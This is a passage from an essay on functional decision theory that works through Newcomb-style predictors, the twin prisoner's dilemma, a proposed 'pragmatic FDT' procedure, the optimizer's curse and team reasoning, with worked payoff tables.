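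His advice about the shrewd person is doubtful with these payoffs. Two-boxing is justified only if the gut feeling responds so little to the agent's reasoning that $\Delta$ is at most 0.001, which seems too low for somebody perceptive. By contrast, two-boxing is correct for the agent who can detect simulations. She gives her function one input inside the simulation and another outside it, which breaks the link between the prediction and her actual choice. The predictor learns only about the simulated choice, so more computing power has not made the prediction more accurate.

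### Between exact copies and correlations

A critic of FDT argued in 2026 that the theory gives no advice about most predictors, because almost none of them runs an exact simulation. Suppose the agent's algorithm outputs "one box". To apply FDT, the agent must work out what the predictor's algorithm would have output if the agent's had output "both boxes". If the two algorithms are different mathematical functions, the critic thinks no fact could settle this, since it is already impossible for the agent's algorithm to output "both boxes".

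On this view, FDT cannot derive the 0.40 in the table. A defender could reply by deriving it from exact matches and chance. Suppose the predictor follows the agent's reasoning exactly in 40% of cases and tosses a coin in the rest. She is right $0.4+0.6\times 0.5=70\%$ of the time, and a change in the function's output changes her forecast in exactly the 40% of cases where she follows the reasoning. But this derivation counts the predictor's reasoning as an exact match even though her neurons differ from the agent's, so it answers the critic only if we have already decided to compare the two at the level of reasons.

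The obvious alternative is for the agent to ask how likely a full box would be if she learned that her algorithm one-boxes, and how likely if she learned that it two-boxes. The critic replies that this turns FDT into an updateless form of EDT. Imagine a gene that 90% of two-boxers and 10% of one-boxers carry, and a predictor who fills the box for anyone without it. The agent would be 90% confident of a full box if she learned that her algorithm one-boxes, and 10% confident if she learned that it two-boxes. She would therefore one-box, for an expected $900,000 instead of $101,000. FDT was supposed to avoid this mistake, since her function's output cannot affect her genes.

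Restricting the theory to correlations with other algorithms does not solve the problem either. The critic imagines an algorithm that checks people for a lesion, then harms the health of those who have it and makes them more likely to smoke. Its output correlates with the agent's choice to smoke, so the restricted theory would advise her not to smoke, even though not smoking would not change what the algorithm found. A defender needs a kind of dependence that can hold between two different algorithms but that the gene and the lesion lack.

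### Choosing the source code freely

Another defender proposed a test in 2020 that meets this demand quite well. Under this test, a prediction depends on an agent to the extent that it relies on correlations that survive when someone freely chooses the agent's source code. In an experimental version, a designer tosses a coin for each of many agents, before the predictor gathers any information, to decide whether to install code that one-boxes or code that two-boxes. $\Delta$ is the difference between the two groups in how often the opaque box is full.

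Suppose 99% of brown-eyed people one-box, 99% of blue-eyed people two-box, and the predictor uses eye colour to predict their choices. The designer's coin doesn't affect eye colour, so the box is full equally often whichever way the coin lands, and the agent should take both boxes. The gene and the lesion give the same result. Now suppose the predictor watches how each agent behaves in other Newcomb problems and infers what sort of code it runs. The coin affects that behaviour, so the box is full more often for one-boxers, even though the predictor never learns what function they compute. The test's author thought that the definition by Yudkowsky and Soares missed this case. A commenter disagreed, arguing that behaviour in other problems depends on the agent's decision procedure.

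The test also makes $\Delta$ a matter of degree. If a predictor becomes slightly better at reading code, the box is full slightly more often for one-boxers, and this changes the advice only when the two options were already worth nearly the same.

The drawback is that this test makes dependence causal. Installing code on one machine affects predictors who later examine that machine, but not a program that an independent inventor wrote for another machine. By this test, the two inventors' programs don't depend on each other, so an agent who relied on it would defect against an independently written twin, as an updateless CDT agent does. For copies from one source file, the result depends on whether the designer's coin selects the file or the code on a single phone, so the modeller again has to decide whether the copies are one agent or two.

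Commenters raised other difficulties. One saw a regress, because an agent who chooses her source code must do so with the source code she already has. Another pointed out that the best code depends on which predictors one expects to meet, since some reward an agent for being readable and others exploit her for it. The most important objection here is that an FDT agent determines the output of a fixed algorithm rather than choosing which algorithm to have.

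This distinction matters in an example from Yudkowsky and Soares. A predictor rewards only agents who pick whichever option comes first in the alphabet, and punishes everyone else. Suppose she also punishes agents who pick that option for another reason. A designer's choice of code then makes an enormous difference to the reward, so the test shows strong dependence. But an agent who weighs consequences gets no reward whichever option they pick, because the reward depends on how they decide. Yudkowsky and Soares call this dilemma unfair and distinguish it from Newcomb's problem, where the predictor cares only about what the agent will choose.

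One could repair the test by changing only the code's output in the present situation and keeping its method fixed. But no designer could run that experiment on a deterministic program, and the repair requires supposing that the same method gives a different output in the same situation, which is the impossible supposition that the source-code test had avoided.

### What the predictor tracks

Perhaps the predictor determines the level of abstraction. A commenter on MacAskill's essay argued that the agent and her simulation are isomorphic, and justified his interpretation by saying that it was the one relevant to the problem. This suggests that we should describe the agent in just enough detail to include everything the forecast depends on.

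Let $s$ be the agent's complete physical state before she chooses, and let $\tau(s)$ be the features that the predictor tracks. Her forecast is some function $g$ of those features. If the same features also determine the agent's choice, then

$$\text{forecast}=g(\tau(s)),\qquad \text{choice}=h(\tau(s)),$$

and a model with only $\tau(s)$, the forecast and the choice leaves out nothing that affects the payoff. For a predictor who models reasons, $\tau$ keeps the reasons and drops the neurons.

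This rule determines which level of abstraction to use, a choice that the mathematics of abstraction left open. Program A subtracts one payoff from the other and program B compares binary digits, so they match at the coarse level H and differ at the finer level H₂. A predictor who asks only whether mutual cooperation pays more than mutual defection will make the same forecast for both programs, so H is the right level for dealing with her. If she instead measures how long a program takes to answer, the difference between subtraction and digit comparison could matter, and H would then be too coarse. The right level therefore depends on a fact about the predictor, which the agent could investigate and be wrong about.

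The rule also explains how a predictor can track reasons without reproducing them. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver will rescue a traveller from the desert only if she expects him to pay her once they reach town. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, an essay in defence of FDT, grants that a driver can't inspect the traveller's source code, but points out that people constantly leak information about the rules they follow. A commenter objects that a traveller who follows FDT would not pay a human driver, because she reads faces and does not run his algorithm, which makes her accuracy irrelevant. The commenter then partly retracts the objection, because the traveller's belief that he will pay might itself result from what his function outputs.

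The second thought is better. If the traveller's face shows what he expects to do, and he expects it because he has worked out what he would do, then the driver is tracking his decision function by reading his face. If he could instead pay $50 to implant a false belief that he will hand over $100, as the commenter also imagines, his face would still match his belief but no longer his decision function. The driver uses the same method in both cases, so whether her forecast tracks his decision function depends partly on him.

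A harder test is an agent whose choice depends on a detail the predictor ignores. Suppose a program deliberates about Newcomb's problem and then, as a last step, reads the final digit of its processor's temperature. If the digit is even, the program follows its conclusion, and if it is odd, the program does the opposite. Even and odd digits are equally likely. The predictor models the deliberation perfectly but knows nothing about the last step.

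This predictor is right only half the time, no better than a coin. Yet the contents of the opaque box depend entirely on the program's deliberation. If it concludes "one box", the box is always full and the program gets $1,000,500 on average. If it concludes "both boxes", the box is always empty and the average is $500. A passport check that is right 70% of the time does not depend on the deliberation at all, so accuracy can understate or overstate the dependence.

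The rule correctly identifies that the box's contents depend on the deliberation, but it runs into trouble when the program supposes that it *acts* differently. Suppose the deliberation in fact concludes "one box". A different act could come from a different conclusion or from a different last step, and the payoff depends on which.

| Digit | Act supposed | Payoff if any change is in the deliberation | Payoff if any change is in the last step |
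|---|---|---|---|
| Even | one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Even | both boxes | $1,000 | **$1,001,000** |
| Odd | one box | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Odd | both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 |

When the digit is odd, the program should take both boxes, whether we suppose that its act changes with the deliberation or with the last step. When the digit is even, it should take one box on the first supposition and both on the second. If we know exactly what the predictor tracks, we know which variable the contents of the box depend on. To choose between the suppositions, we also need to know which variable the agent sets when she decides.

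We might say that an agent decides by deliberating, and that the last step happens to her decision afterwards, like a tremor in the hand. This is plausible if the last step is a temperature reading that nobody planned. It is less plausible if the agent added the step herself so that she could reason like a one-boxer and then take both boxes. She then had a reason for adding it, and a predictor who models all her reasons would include that one and leave the box empty. Her plan would work only against a predictor who doesn't model her reason for adding the step.

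The rule also requires someone to do the tracking. Two strangers who play the twin prisoner's dilemma in separate rooms may reason alike without either forecasting the other. Neither stranger's choice responds to any feature of the other, so the situation does not supply a $\tau$. If FDT is to recommend cooperation there, something else must determine the level at which the strangers count as twins.

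## An agent that selects a mapping by what it would gain

If nobody is predicting an agent's choice, no predictor can fix the level at which she and a stranger count as twins. She might then look for a level that benefits her. In July 2026, a defender of FDT who has published academic work on decision theory proposed a procedure of this kind, which he calls pragmatic FDT. He designed it to avoid the objections in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* and *On Functional Decision Theory*, so he doesn't define when two algorithms are the same, and he hopes to do without impossible suppositions. His agent only asks whether she can construct a mapping between her own decision process and something else in the world, check it, and gain by acting on it.

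### The four steps

A mapping here is a relabelling of the kind that connected the two calculators. Let $f$ be a rule from situations to acts that the agent could follow, and let $\varphi$ translate her inputs and outputs into those of the other process. If the mapping holds and she follows $f$, the other process follows $\varphi\circ f\circ\varphi^{-1}$, which is her own rule in its terms. The agent proceeds as follows:

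1. She works out which act CDT recommends and what it is worth. This is her baseline.
2. She searches for mappings that are likely to hold.
3. She scores each mapping by finding the rule that would pay best, allowing for the chance that the mapping fails and the world behaves as CDT expected.
4. She adopts the mapping with the highest score if that score beats the baseline. Otherwise she does what CDT recommends.

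Let $q$ be the probability that $\varphi$ holds, $w_0$ what the rest of the world does according to the CDT calculation, and $u$ her payoff. The score is

$$S(\varphi)=\max_f\Big[q\,u\big(f,\ \varphi\circ f\circ\varphi^{-1}\big)+(1-q)\,u(f,w_0)\Big].$$

A mapping is exploitable if its score is higher than the baseline. In Newcomb's problem with a simulator, the agent easily finds a mapping from her decision to the simulation's, and it is exploitable because she gets $1,000,000 if she relies on it and takes one box. If the predictor instead looks for a gene that correlates with two-boxing, she would need a mapping from her decision to her genes. There is no case in which somebody's gene changed with the decision, so she takes both boxes.

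The defender starts from CDT because people agree more about what it recommends than about what EDT recommends. An agent who finds no exploitable mapping is a CDT agent.

### Mappings that cover only part of a process

A mapping doesn't have to cover everything. One calculator may have a key that the other lacks, and smashing one need not correspond to any event in the other. The defender says useful abstractions often have such gaps, as time zones do at the South Pole. Two negotiators from the same culture might respond alike to an insultingly low offer and differ in everything else. The defender thinks the smallest mappings are often the most useful. An agent playing the prisoner's dilemma against an identical copy could match every detail of her thoughts to the copy's, but she only needs to know that both will cooperate or both will defect.

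Partial mappings let an agent put off choosing a level of abstraction. If programs A and B match at one level and differ at the next, an agent running A can rely on the part they share without deciding whether they are the same program. But partial mappings are easy to find, because the less a mapping covers, the fewer observations can contradict it. An agent that puts no restrictions on its mappings can match itself to almost anything.

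Requiring a mapping to be exploitable excludes many of the absurd ones. MacAskill worried that some part of the US economy might happen to run the agent's algorithm. The defender answers that nobody has proposed a plausible mapping between his brain and the economy that he could exploit. To exploit a mapping, the agent has to understand its inputs and outputs and know how her choice of rule affects what she gets. The lack of such a mapping is a good reason for her to ignore the economy when she decides, but parts of the economy could still depend on her without her knowing how to profit from it.

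The agent must also be able to carry out the act the mapping recommends. In Parfit's hitchhiker, the traveller can see that he would get a lift if he appeared fully trustworthy, but he may not be able to appear so at will. The best output he can produce may be to become willing to pay, by dwelling on his gratitude to the driver.

### How the agent checks a mapping

The defender argues that an agent can check a mapping without any new metaphysics. She can accept near-exact copies and faithful simulations of herself with almost no investigation. Identical code on two machines computes the same function unless the hardware interferes, for example through an overflow or a difference in timing. Programs with different code can also compute the same function, like two chess engines that always pick the same move. If the agent can't see inside the other process, she can give it many inputs and try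 hard to find one where its output differs from hers. If someone claims to predict her, she can examine the predictor's record and run randomised trials.

A proof that two programs are equivalent covers every act, including those that nobody takes, whereas testing a closed box covers only what it did on the inputs tried. If a box has matched the agent in a thousand different games, that record supports a mapping, but she still has to assume, as with the three buttons, that the same pairing holds in today's game.

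A randomised trial can't distinguish a perfect simulator from a predictor who checks passports if a coin determines the player's act after the prediction, because each predictor will be right half the time. The coin has to select the player's source code before the predictor looks, and even then the trial detects only causal dependence.

### The twin dilemma and its baseline

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, suppose the mapping "we both cooperate or both defect" holds with probability $q$, and the twin defects otherwise. CDT recommends defecting, which pays $1,000. Cooperating pays $1,000,000 if the mapping holds and nothing if it fails, so its expected value is $1{,}000{,}000\,q$ dollars. The agent cooperates when $q$ exceeds 0.001.

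This is the threshold that an agent reaches by dividing her credence between two graphs. The procedure gives a different answer, however, if she expects the twin to cooperate when the mapping fails. Let $c$ be the chance of cooperation that she uses in the CDT calculation. Defecting is then worth $1{,}000{,}000\,c+1{,}000$ dollars by that calculation, and cooperating on the mapping is worth $1{,}000{,}000\,(q+(1-q)c)$. Cooperating wins only if

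$$q(1-c)>0.001.$$

Suppose she has watched thousands of pairs who follow pragmatic FDT, all of whom cooperated, and she sets $c$ at 0.9995. No value of $q$ can satisfy the inequality, because even certainty about the mapping gives only 0.0005. The earlier pairs' cooperation has raised the baseline so high that cooperating no longer looks worthwhile to her. She therefore defects, although she may be certain that her twin will do whatever she does, and each of them gets $1,000.

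The comparison is mistaken because its baseline value for defection, $1,000,500, is calculated as if the mapping fails. If she also accounted for the chance that the mapping holds when valuing defection, it would be worth $1{,}000\,q+(1-q)(1{,}000{,}000\,c+1{,}000)$ dollars, and cooperation would again be worth more whenever $q$ exceeded 0.001, for any $c$.

The defender sees the option of returning to the baseline as protection. When others try to extort the agent by predicting her, she declines to act on the mapping, and an extortionist who foresees this may not bother to threaten her. But a twin isn't threatening anyone, and will keep matching the agent whether or not she acts on the mapping.

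The agent could also commit herself to cooperating before she has seen any record. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes FDT's advice as a general promise to do whatever it would have been good to promise in advance. Such a promise would stop a good record from tempting her to defect. But the essay concedes in a footnote that she still needs the right counterfactuals when the other agent is similar but not identical to her. She can't work out which promise would be good until she knows which strangers it would affect, and for that she needs a mapping.

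### Acting on one mapping or on all of them

An agent can reasonably use payoffs to decide which mappings to investigate. In the stag hunt, two players do best if both hunt a stag, but a player who hunts it alone gets nothing. If the agent and her copy would both hunt the stag anyway, confirming that their choices match would waste effort, because nothing she learned would change what she did. An agent with limited time should check only the mappings that might change her decision.

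Pragmatic FDT also uses payoffs to select the one mapping the agent acts on. This can mislead her even when all her probabilities are correct. Suppose she has found three mappings, exactly one of which holds, and must choose between acts X and Y. The baseline is worth 0, and X and Y are also worth 0 if CDT's assumptions about the world are correct.

| Mapping | Probability | X pays | Y pays | Score of the mapping |
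|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 10 | 0 | 4, from X |
| Second | 0.3 | 0 | 9 | 2.7, from Y |
| Third | 0.3 | 0 | 9 | 2.7, from Y |
| Average over all three | | 4 | **5.4** | |

The first mapping has the highest score, so the agent adopts it and does X, which is worth 4 on average. Y would be worth 5.4 on average, because it yields 9 with probability 0.6. The second and third mappings both recommend Y, but the procedure scores each too low because it counts Y as yielding nothing whenever the mapping being scored fails. When the second mapping fails, the third still holds in three of every seven cases, and Y yields 9 in those cases too.

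The ordinary rule is to average each act over everything that might be the case. Kocurek writes expected utility in this way, as a sum over all states of the world, and "this mapping holds" can be one of those states:

$$\underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \sum_{\varphi}P(\varphi)\,u(a,\varphi).$$

An agent that averages across mappings can also choose a compromise. Suppose a third act, Z, yields 6 under every mapping and nothing if the world behaves as CDT assumes. Its average value is 6, more than that of X or Y, but pragmatic FDT never selects it because each individual mapping favours another act. In some games, such as the one with three buttons, the two rules select the same act.

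A defender could answer that the second and third mappings should count as one, since both recommend Y. A partial mapping that kept only what they share would have a probability of 0.6 and a score of 5.4, and it would win. That gives the right act, but it brings back the problem pragmatic FDT was meant to avoid, because whether the agent does X or Y then depends on a choice of level: whether she describes the same possibilities as two mappings or as one. Averaging gives the same answer under either description.

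The reason to adopt a single mapping is that averaging over several takes more work. Mappings often overlap, so the agent may need to know what each act would yield if several held at once. She might reasonably stop at one mapping when it is far more probable than the others, but not when several are about equally likely.

### Why a longer search flatters the winner

The probabilities in these examples are exact, whereas an agent that searches for mappings has to estimate them. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that if we choose the option with the highest estimated value, we should expect it to be worth less than its estimate, even when none of the estimates is biased, because options we have overrated by chance are more likely to be chosen. In the paper's illustration, which the reference entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options are all worth zero and each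 estimate has a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

Suppose an agent has a baseline of $40. Each mapping she finds connects her to a different process and recommends a different act, which pays $100 if the mapping holds and nothing otherwise. Every mapping has a true probability of 0.3, so acting on any one of them is worth $30 on average, and she should keep the baseline. Her estimates of the probabilities are right on average, but they have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1.

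| Mappings searched | Highest estimated value, on average | Chance that at least one beats the baseline | True value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30 | 16% | $30 |
| 3 | $38 | 40% | $30 |
| 10 | $45 | 82% | $30 |
| 100 | $55 | over 99% | $30 |

The more she searches, the surer she is to abandon a good baseline for something worse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which studies language models that select among changes to themselves, gives a general formula for this effect. If the estimates share no common error, the best of $K$ candidates is overrated on average by

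$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the estimates, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and $\kappa_K$ is the average highest value among $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. In the example, $\sigma$ is $10 and $h^2$ is zero, because the mappings are all equally good.

Accepting only the mappings that beat the baseline adds to the bias. The same paper considers a single candidate whose true value falls short of the baseline by an amount $e$, with errors whose standard deviation is also $e$. The estimate of its value is right on average, but when the candidate is accepted, the estimate is too high by about $1.53e$ on average. In the example, $e$ is $10, so an agent who examines just one mapping, and adopts it only when it looks better than the baseline, will overrate it by about $15 on average when she adopts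 it.

Even a careful agent could do this when deciding whether to vote. A commenter in the 2026 debate about FDT argued that it may be hard to estimate how strongly one person's decision influences similar voters, but that the rule is easy, namely that one should vote if the influence is at least, say, 0.02. An agent could take "similar voters" to mean her neighbours, people of her age, readers of her newspaper or people who reason as she does. If she estimates the influence for each group and acts on the highest estimate, that estimate is likely to reach the threshold even if the true influence is below it for every group.

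She can correct for this by moving every estimate towards the average, and further when the estimates are less reliable. A statistician's blog post, also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026), notes that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which makes adjustments of this kind. If half the variance in her estimates came from real differences between the mappings, an estimate of $50 against an average of $30 would fall to $40. If none of it did, every estimate would become $30 and she would keep her baseline. In a 2007 correction to some of their figures, Smith and Winkler confirmed that the overrating shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart. An exact copy of the agent's program should therefore stand out among many weak mappings. But to make the adjustment, she needs some idea of how often mappings of this sort hold, including for acts that nobody has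 taken.

### What fresh cases can repair

The agent could instead test the winning mapping on cases she did not use to select it. This works for errors due to chance. If she picked the best of ten mappings because its estimate happened to be high, new and equally careful estimates of it will average 0.3, and she will usually see that the mapping isn't worth adopting.

A new estimate from fresh cases can repeat the error in the first one. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) give the example of a treatment with doses from 0 to 1, whose benefit rises steadily up to a dose of 0.99 and then drops to nothing at 1. An analyst who fits a straight line from the origin will be nearly right for almost every dose. But because the line keeps rising, she recommends a dose of 1 and promises 99.5% of the greatest possible benefit, and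 the patient gets none. A second sample of any size would give her the same line.

The same problem appeared in a simulation of a programme that assigns refugees to cities. The data were built so that no assignment could improve employment over a random one, yet the usual method reported gains of around 60%. That method uses a model to estimate what would have happened to each refugee in another city. Training a separate model on separate data doesn't remove the biases that the two models share, and an optimiser selects the assignments whose estimated results those biases inflate.

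An agent uses a mapping to infer what another process would have done if she had acted differently. Suppose she and another player have both defected in every game so far. This record fits both the mapping "the other player does what I do" and the hypothesis that the other player always defects. Holding back half of the games as a test would not help her decide between the two, because she cooperated in none of the games.

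Bastani and colleagues recommend evaluating a policy on past cases in which random assignment happened to pick the same action the policy would have, so that nobody has to guess the outcome of an action that wasn't taken. This method requires actions to vary, so it can't use the record of an agent who always does the same thing in the same situation. If she starts choosing by coin toss, her actions will vary, but the trial will then measure how choosing by coin toss affects the other player, whereas the mapping was about what both players decide by reasoning.

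### Agents who find different mappings

The defender acknowledges that pragmatic FDT can fail in several ways. A useful mapping may be too hard for the agent to find. The agent also can't assume that she will always find a mapping if one exists, because that assumption can lead to contradictions. Finding the mapping might amount to proving her own consistency, or the mapping might exist only if she fails to find it. A predictor could also target the procedure by rewarding her for choosing her second-best option instead of her best.

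His approach still involves some impossible suppositions too, because the agent scores a mapping by considering rules that she will not follow. He relies on fixed standards for what counts as a likely mapping to stop her from following these suppositions to a contradiction. In a more speculative note, he suggests that counterfactuals don't really exist, and that when we talk about what would have happened, we are comparing similar situations in which people acted differently. On that view, the agent has to decide which situations count as similar, and this again depends on which differences she ignores.

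He also accepts that agents with different abilities to find mappings will legitimately make different decisions. This is reasonable in Newcomb's problem, because a player who can tell that the predictor runs a simulation has a reason to take one box, while a player who can't tell has to act on what she knows.

Selecting a mapping by what the agent would gain causes more trouble when the agents face each other. Suppose the phone program proves that it and the mainframe program compare payoffs in the same way, so it adopts the mapping and cooperates. The mainframe has less time to search, finds nothing and defects, as CDT recommends. The phone gets nothing and the mainframe gets $1,001,000. Both programs followed pragmatic FDT correctly, but the phone's mapping was false because it covered the comparison of payoffs and left out the search. Before either program can rely on a mapping, it has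 to estimate whether the other will also find one and act on it.

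## A player who can reason as "I" or as "we"

The phone program and the mainframe program diverged because only one found a mapping. Perhaps an agent should skip the search for one and decide directly how broadly to describe herself.

Suppose each player in the twin prisoner's dilemma first chooses how to describe herself. She defects if she describes herself narrowly, as one person in one room, and cooperates if she describes herself broadly, as whatever weighs the reasons that both players share.

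| | Other picks wide | Other picks narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Player picks wide | $1,000,000 each | Player $0, other $1,001,000 |
| Player picks narrow | Player $1,001,000, other $0 | $1,000 each |

This is the original dilemma with new labels, so if the players choose their descriptions independently, a player earns $1,000 more by choosing the narrow one, whatever the other player does.

If the picks are linked, so that the players match, going wide pays $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. For the picks to be linked in FDT's terms, the two players' processes for picking a description must count as the same function, and whether they do depends on the level at which we compare them. Neither player picked that level. Letting them pick it too would only add another game with the same payoffs, in which going wide is a mistake unless the new picks are linked. However many rounds we add, either the earliest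 pick depends on a level that nobody picked, or there is no link.

As in the original dilemma, a small chance that the players' decisions are linked is enough to justify reasoning as "we", but a player can't raise that chance by preferring to reason that way.

### Asking what we should do

Economists and philosophers have worked on a similar idea, called team reasoning, since the 1960s. A team reasoner asks "What should we do?", works out which combination of actions would best serve the team's aim, and does her part in it. Gold and Sugden compare the main versions in *Theories of Team Agency* (2007).

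Part of the motivation is a game called Hi-Lo. Two players each choose "high" or "low". They get 10 each if both choose high, 1 each if both choose low, and nothing if they differ. Nearly everyone chooses high. Gold and Sugden mention an unpublished experiment by Nicholas Bardsley in which 54 of 56 students chose high, and just as many did when low paid nine tenths as much as high. Standard game theory can't explain why this is the rational choice. Under the theory, a player should choose high if she expects the other to choose high, and low if she expects the other to choose low. But the other player's expectations depend on hers in the same way, so the theory doesn't yield a recommendation.

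Gold and Sugden write team reasoning as an argument. A member of a group $S$ starts from three facts that everyone in $S$ knows, knows that the others know, and so on. Each member identifies with $S$, meaning that she thinks of it as a single agent with a single objective. Each wants some measure $U$ of the group's success to be as high as possible. Exactly one combination of actions, $A$, makes $U$ highest. The member concludes that she should do her part in $A$. If $S$ contains only her, this is ordinary individual reasoning.

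In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can reach two conclusions: "I should defect" and "we should not both defect". Gold and Sugden accept both arguments as valid but hold that their premises are incompatible, because one presupposes that I am the agent and the other that we are. Reasoning about means requires an agent with an aim, so it can't resolve a conflict between a player's sense of herself as an individual and as a member of the pair. In *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, Gold and Colman (2018) likewise defend a conditional claim, that playing for the outcome that is best for everyone can be rational if the player identifies with the group.

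### Whether a player can choose to think "we"

Michael Bacharach, the economist who developed the most detailed model of team reasoning, denied that players choose whether to reason as "I" or as "we". In Bacharach (1999), there may be several teams for which a player could reason, and which one she reasons for is a matter of probability. He later attributed this to her frame, the set of concepts she uses to think about her situation. He compared the prisoner's dilemma to the drawing that people see as either a duck or a rabbit. A player tends to see a problem for "us" if she is struck by how much both gain from cooperating, but she may see a problem for "me" if it strikes her that the other player could double-cross her.

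The philosopher David Gauthier proposed in 1975 that each player should choose the description of the game that could lead to the best result for everyone, provided that everyone chooses it. In the game above, that is the wide description. Bacharach objected, in notes quoted in Smerilli's *We-thinking and vacillation between frames* (2010), that changing a description for convenience is like changing a belief for convenience, and that "surely you must describe the world as you find it". The objection to Gauthier is fair, but it has less force against pragmatic FDT, which at least requires a mapping to be likely before the agent may profit from it.

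Bacharach could not treat identification with a group as an action of that group either. Gold and Sugden explain in a note that doing so would start an infinite regress in his framework. The members have to think of themselves as a group before there is a team that could act. One player can still influence another's frame, for instance by asking "Would you like to dance?", but on Bacharach's view neither dancer chooses to see the evening as something they do together.

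The philosopher Susan Hurley took the opposite view. She held that we should survey the units of agency possible in the circumstances, ask which should act, and contribute to the best one. In *The limits of individualism are not the limits of rationality* (2003), she defended this idea by arguing that judging actions by their consequences doesn't require the unit to be an individual. She explains in *Rational Agency, Cooperation and Mind-reading* that we can calculate the consequences of what any unit does, given what happens outside it.

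A person who compares units before belonging to one needs an aim that isn't tied to any of them. Hurley appeals to goals that ought to be pursued, whoever pursues them. Martin Hollis and Robert Sugden answered in 1993 that a choice can be rational only for a particular agent. Even if there are such goals, they solve the game of descriptions by changing what the players want. Suppose the goal is to raise the players' average payoff. If the other player goes wide, the average is $1,000,000 for going wide and $500,500 for going narrow. If the other player goes narrow, it is $500,500 for going wide and $1,000 for going narrow. Going wide is better in both cases, even if their choices aren't linked, but the players no longer have the aims that made the game a prisoner's dilemma.

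In Sugden's own version, a player decides whether to endorse team reasoning, but her endorsement doesn't commit her to any act until she has reason to believe that the other members have endorsed it too. Gold and Sugden liken this to a treaty that takes effect only when enough countries have ratified it.

We can apply the treaty to the game of descriptions by letting the wide description take effect only if both players sign. Signing then pays $1,000,000 if the other player signs and $1,000 if she doesn't, while declining always pays $1,000. Signing is never worse and may be much better, whether or not the picks are linked. But the treaty works because each side can find out whether the other has signed. Players in separate rooms can't, so they have to rely on how people in their position have usually behaved. If one of them cooperates on that basis, the other gains $1,000 by defecting.

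Kant's ethics has a parallel problem. Kant tests an action by its maxim, the principle on which the agent acts, and forbids the action if she could not consistently will that everyone act on that principle. Elizabeth Anscombe objected in *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958) that this test is useless until we stipulate which descriptions of an action are relevant. A man who borrows money that he won't repay fails the test if his maxim is to make false promises whenever he needs cash, since nobody would lend if everyone did that. But lending would survive if everyone made false promises only to lenders named Ambrose, so a maxim that specific would pass. Kantians such as Onora O'Neill reply that a maxim is the underlying principle that guides the agent, without the incidental details. The borrower would have lied to a lender with any other name, so the name is not part of his maxim. On this view,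 he can misreport his maxim but can't choose it to suit himself, much as Bacharach's players can't choose their frames. An agent using FDT could borrow this reply to work out which details of her situation make no difference to her own choice, but she would also need to know whose choices would in fact change with hers, and Kant's test only has her imagine everyone acting as she does.

### When only some players think "we"

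Bacharach's model allows for players who never see the game as a problem for "us". Each player thinks "we" with probability $\omega$, independently of the other, and otherwise defects. Those who think "we" share a sense of how large $\omega$ is. They look for the best protocol, a plan that assigns an action to each player and binds only those who turn out to think "we".

Suppose the players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one cooperates, she gets −4 and the defector gets 4. Let the team's aim be the average payoff, which is 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 when the players differ. The protocol "both defect" yields 1 for certain. The protocol "both cooperate" yields 3 if both players think "we", 0 if only one does, and 1 if neither does, so its expected value is

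$$3\omega^2+0\cdot 2\omega(1-\omega)+(1-\omega)^2=4\omega^2-2\omega+1.$$

This is greater than 1 exactly when $\omega>1/2$. Assigning cooperation to only one player yields $1-\omega$, which is worse than mutual defection for any positive $\omega$. Team members should therefore cooperate if more than half of all players think "we".

The formula includes the case in which neither player thinks "we", although a player doing this calculation knows that she does. If she used that knowledge, she would value mutual cooperation at $3\omega$ and mutual defection at 1, so she would favour cooperating once $\omega$ passed one third. The two calculations give different answers when $\omega$ is 0.4, for example, and the original answer is better for the team. Over many games, pairs would average 0.84 if team members cooperated and 1 if they defected. The player who uses her knowledge overlooks the games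 in which she would have been the defector and the other player the team member she exploited. The original calculation avoids this mistake because it is updateless, like FDT.

With this model, Gold and Sugden can explain why 40 to 50 per cent of people typically cooperate in experiments with a one-shot, anonymous prisoner's dilemma played for money. On their account, some players see a problem for "us" and the rest see a problem for "me", and each group finds its own answer obvious. The model's weakness is that it takes $\omega$ as given. Smerilli reports that Bacharach regarded this as a gap and died before he could fill it. She proposes that players vacillate between the two frames and can notice a frame without acting on it, so someone can see the case for "us" and still reason as "me".

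### Whose payoff, and which choices

Team reasoning changes whose payoff a player pursues, while FDT keeps her aims the same and changes what she believes her choice determines. In the same game, suppose an FDT agent gives probability $\omega$ to the other player running her decision function, and expects him to defect otherwise. If her function outputs "cooperate", she expects $3\omega-4(1-\omega)=7\omega-4$. If it outputs "defect", she gets 1 either way. She therefore cooperates only if $\omega$ exceeds 5/7, about 0.71.

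| $\omega$ | Team's average if its members cooperate | FDT agent's own payoff if her function cooperates | Either value under defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.84 | −1.2 | 1 |
| 0.6 | **1.24** | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.8 | **1.96** | **1.6** | 1 |

At 0.6, the team member cooperates and the FDT agent defects. Both face the same risk of losing 4 to a defector, but the team member also counts the defector's gain of 4.

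Team reasoning and FDT differ even more with the payoffs of the twin dilemma. The average payoff there is $500,500 when only one player cooperates and $1,000 when both defect. A player who aims to maximize the average should therefore cooperate even with somebody she knows will defect. An FDT agent would defect, because the other person's choice doesn't depend on hers. Gold and Sugden acknowledge that in such cases a team reasoner has no assurance that the other player will do his part, although many people would expect a team to have that assurance. Sugden's *Team reasoning and intentional cooperation for mutual benefit* (2014) replaces the common utility function with a search for the members' common interests.

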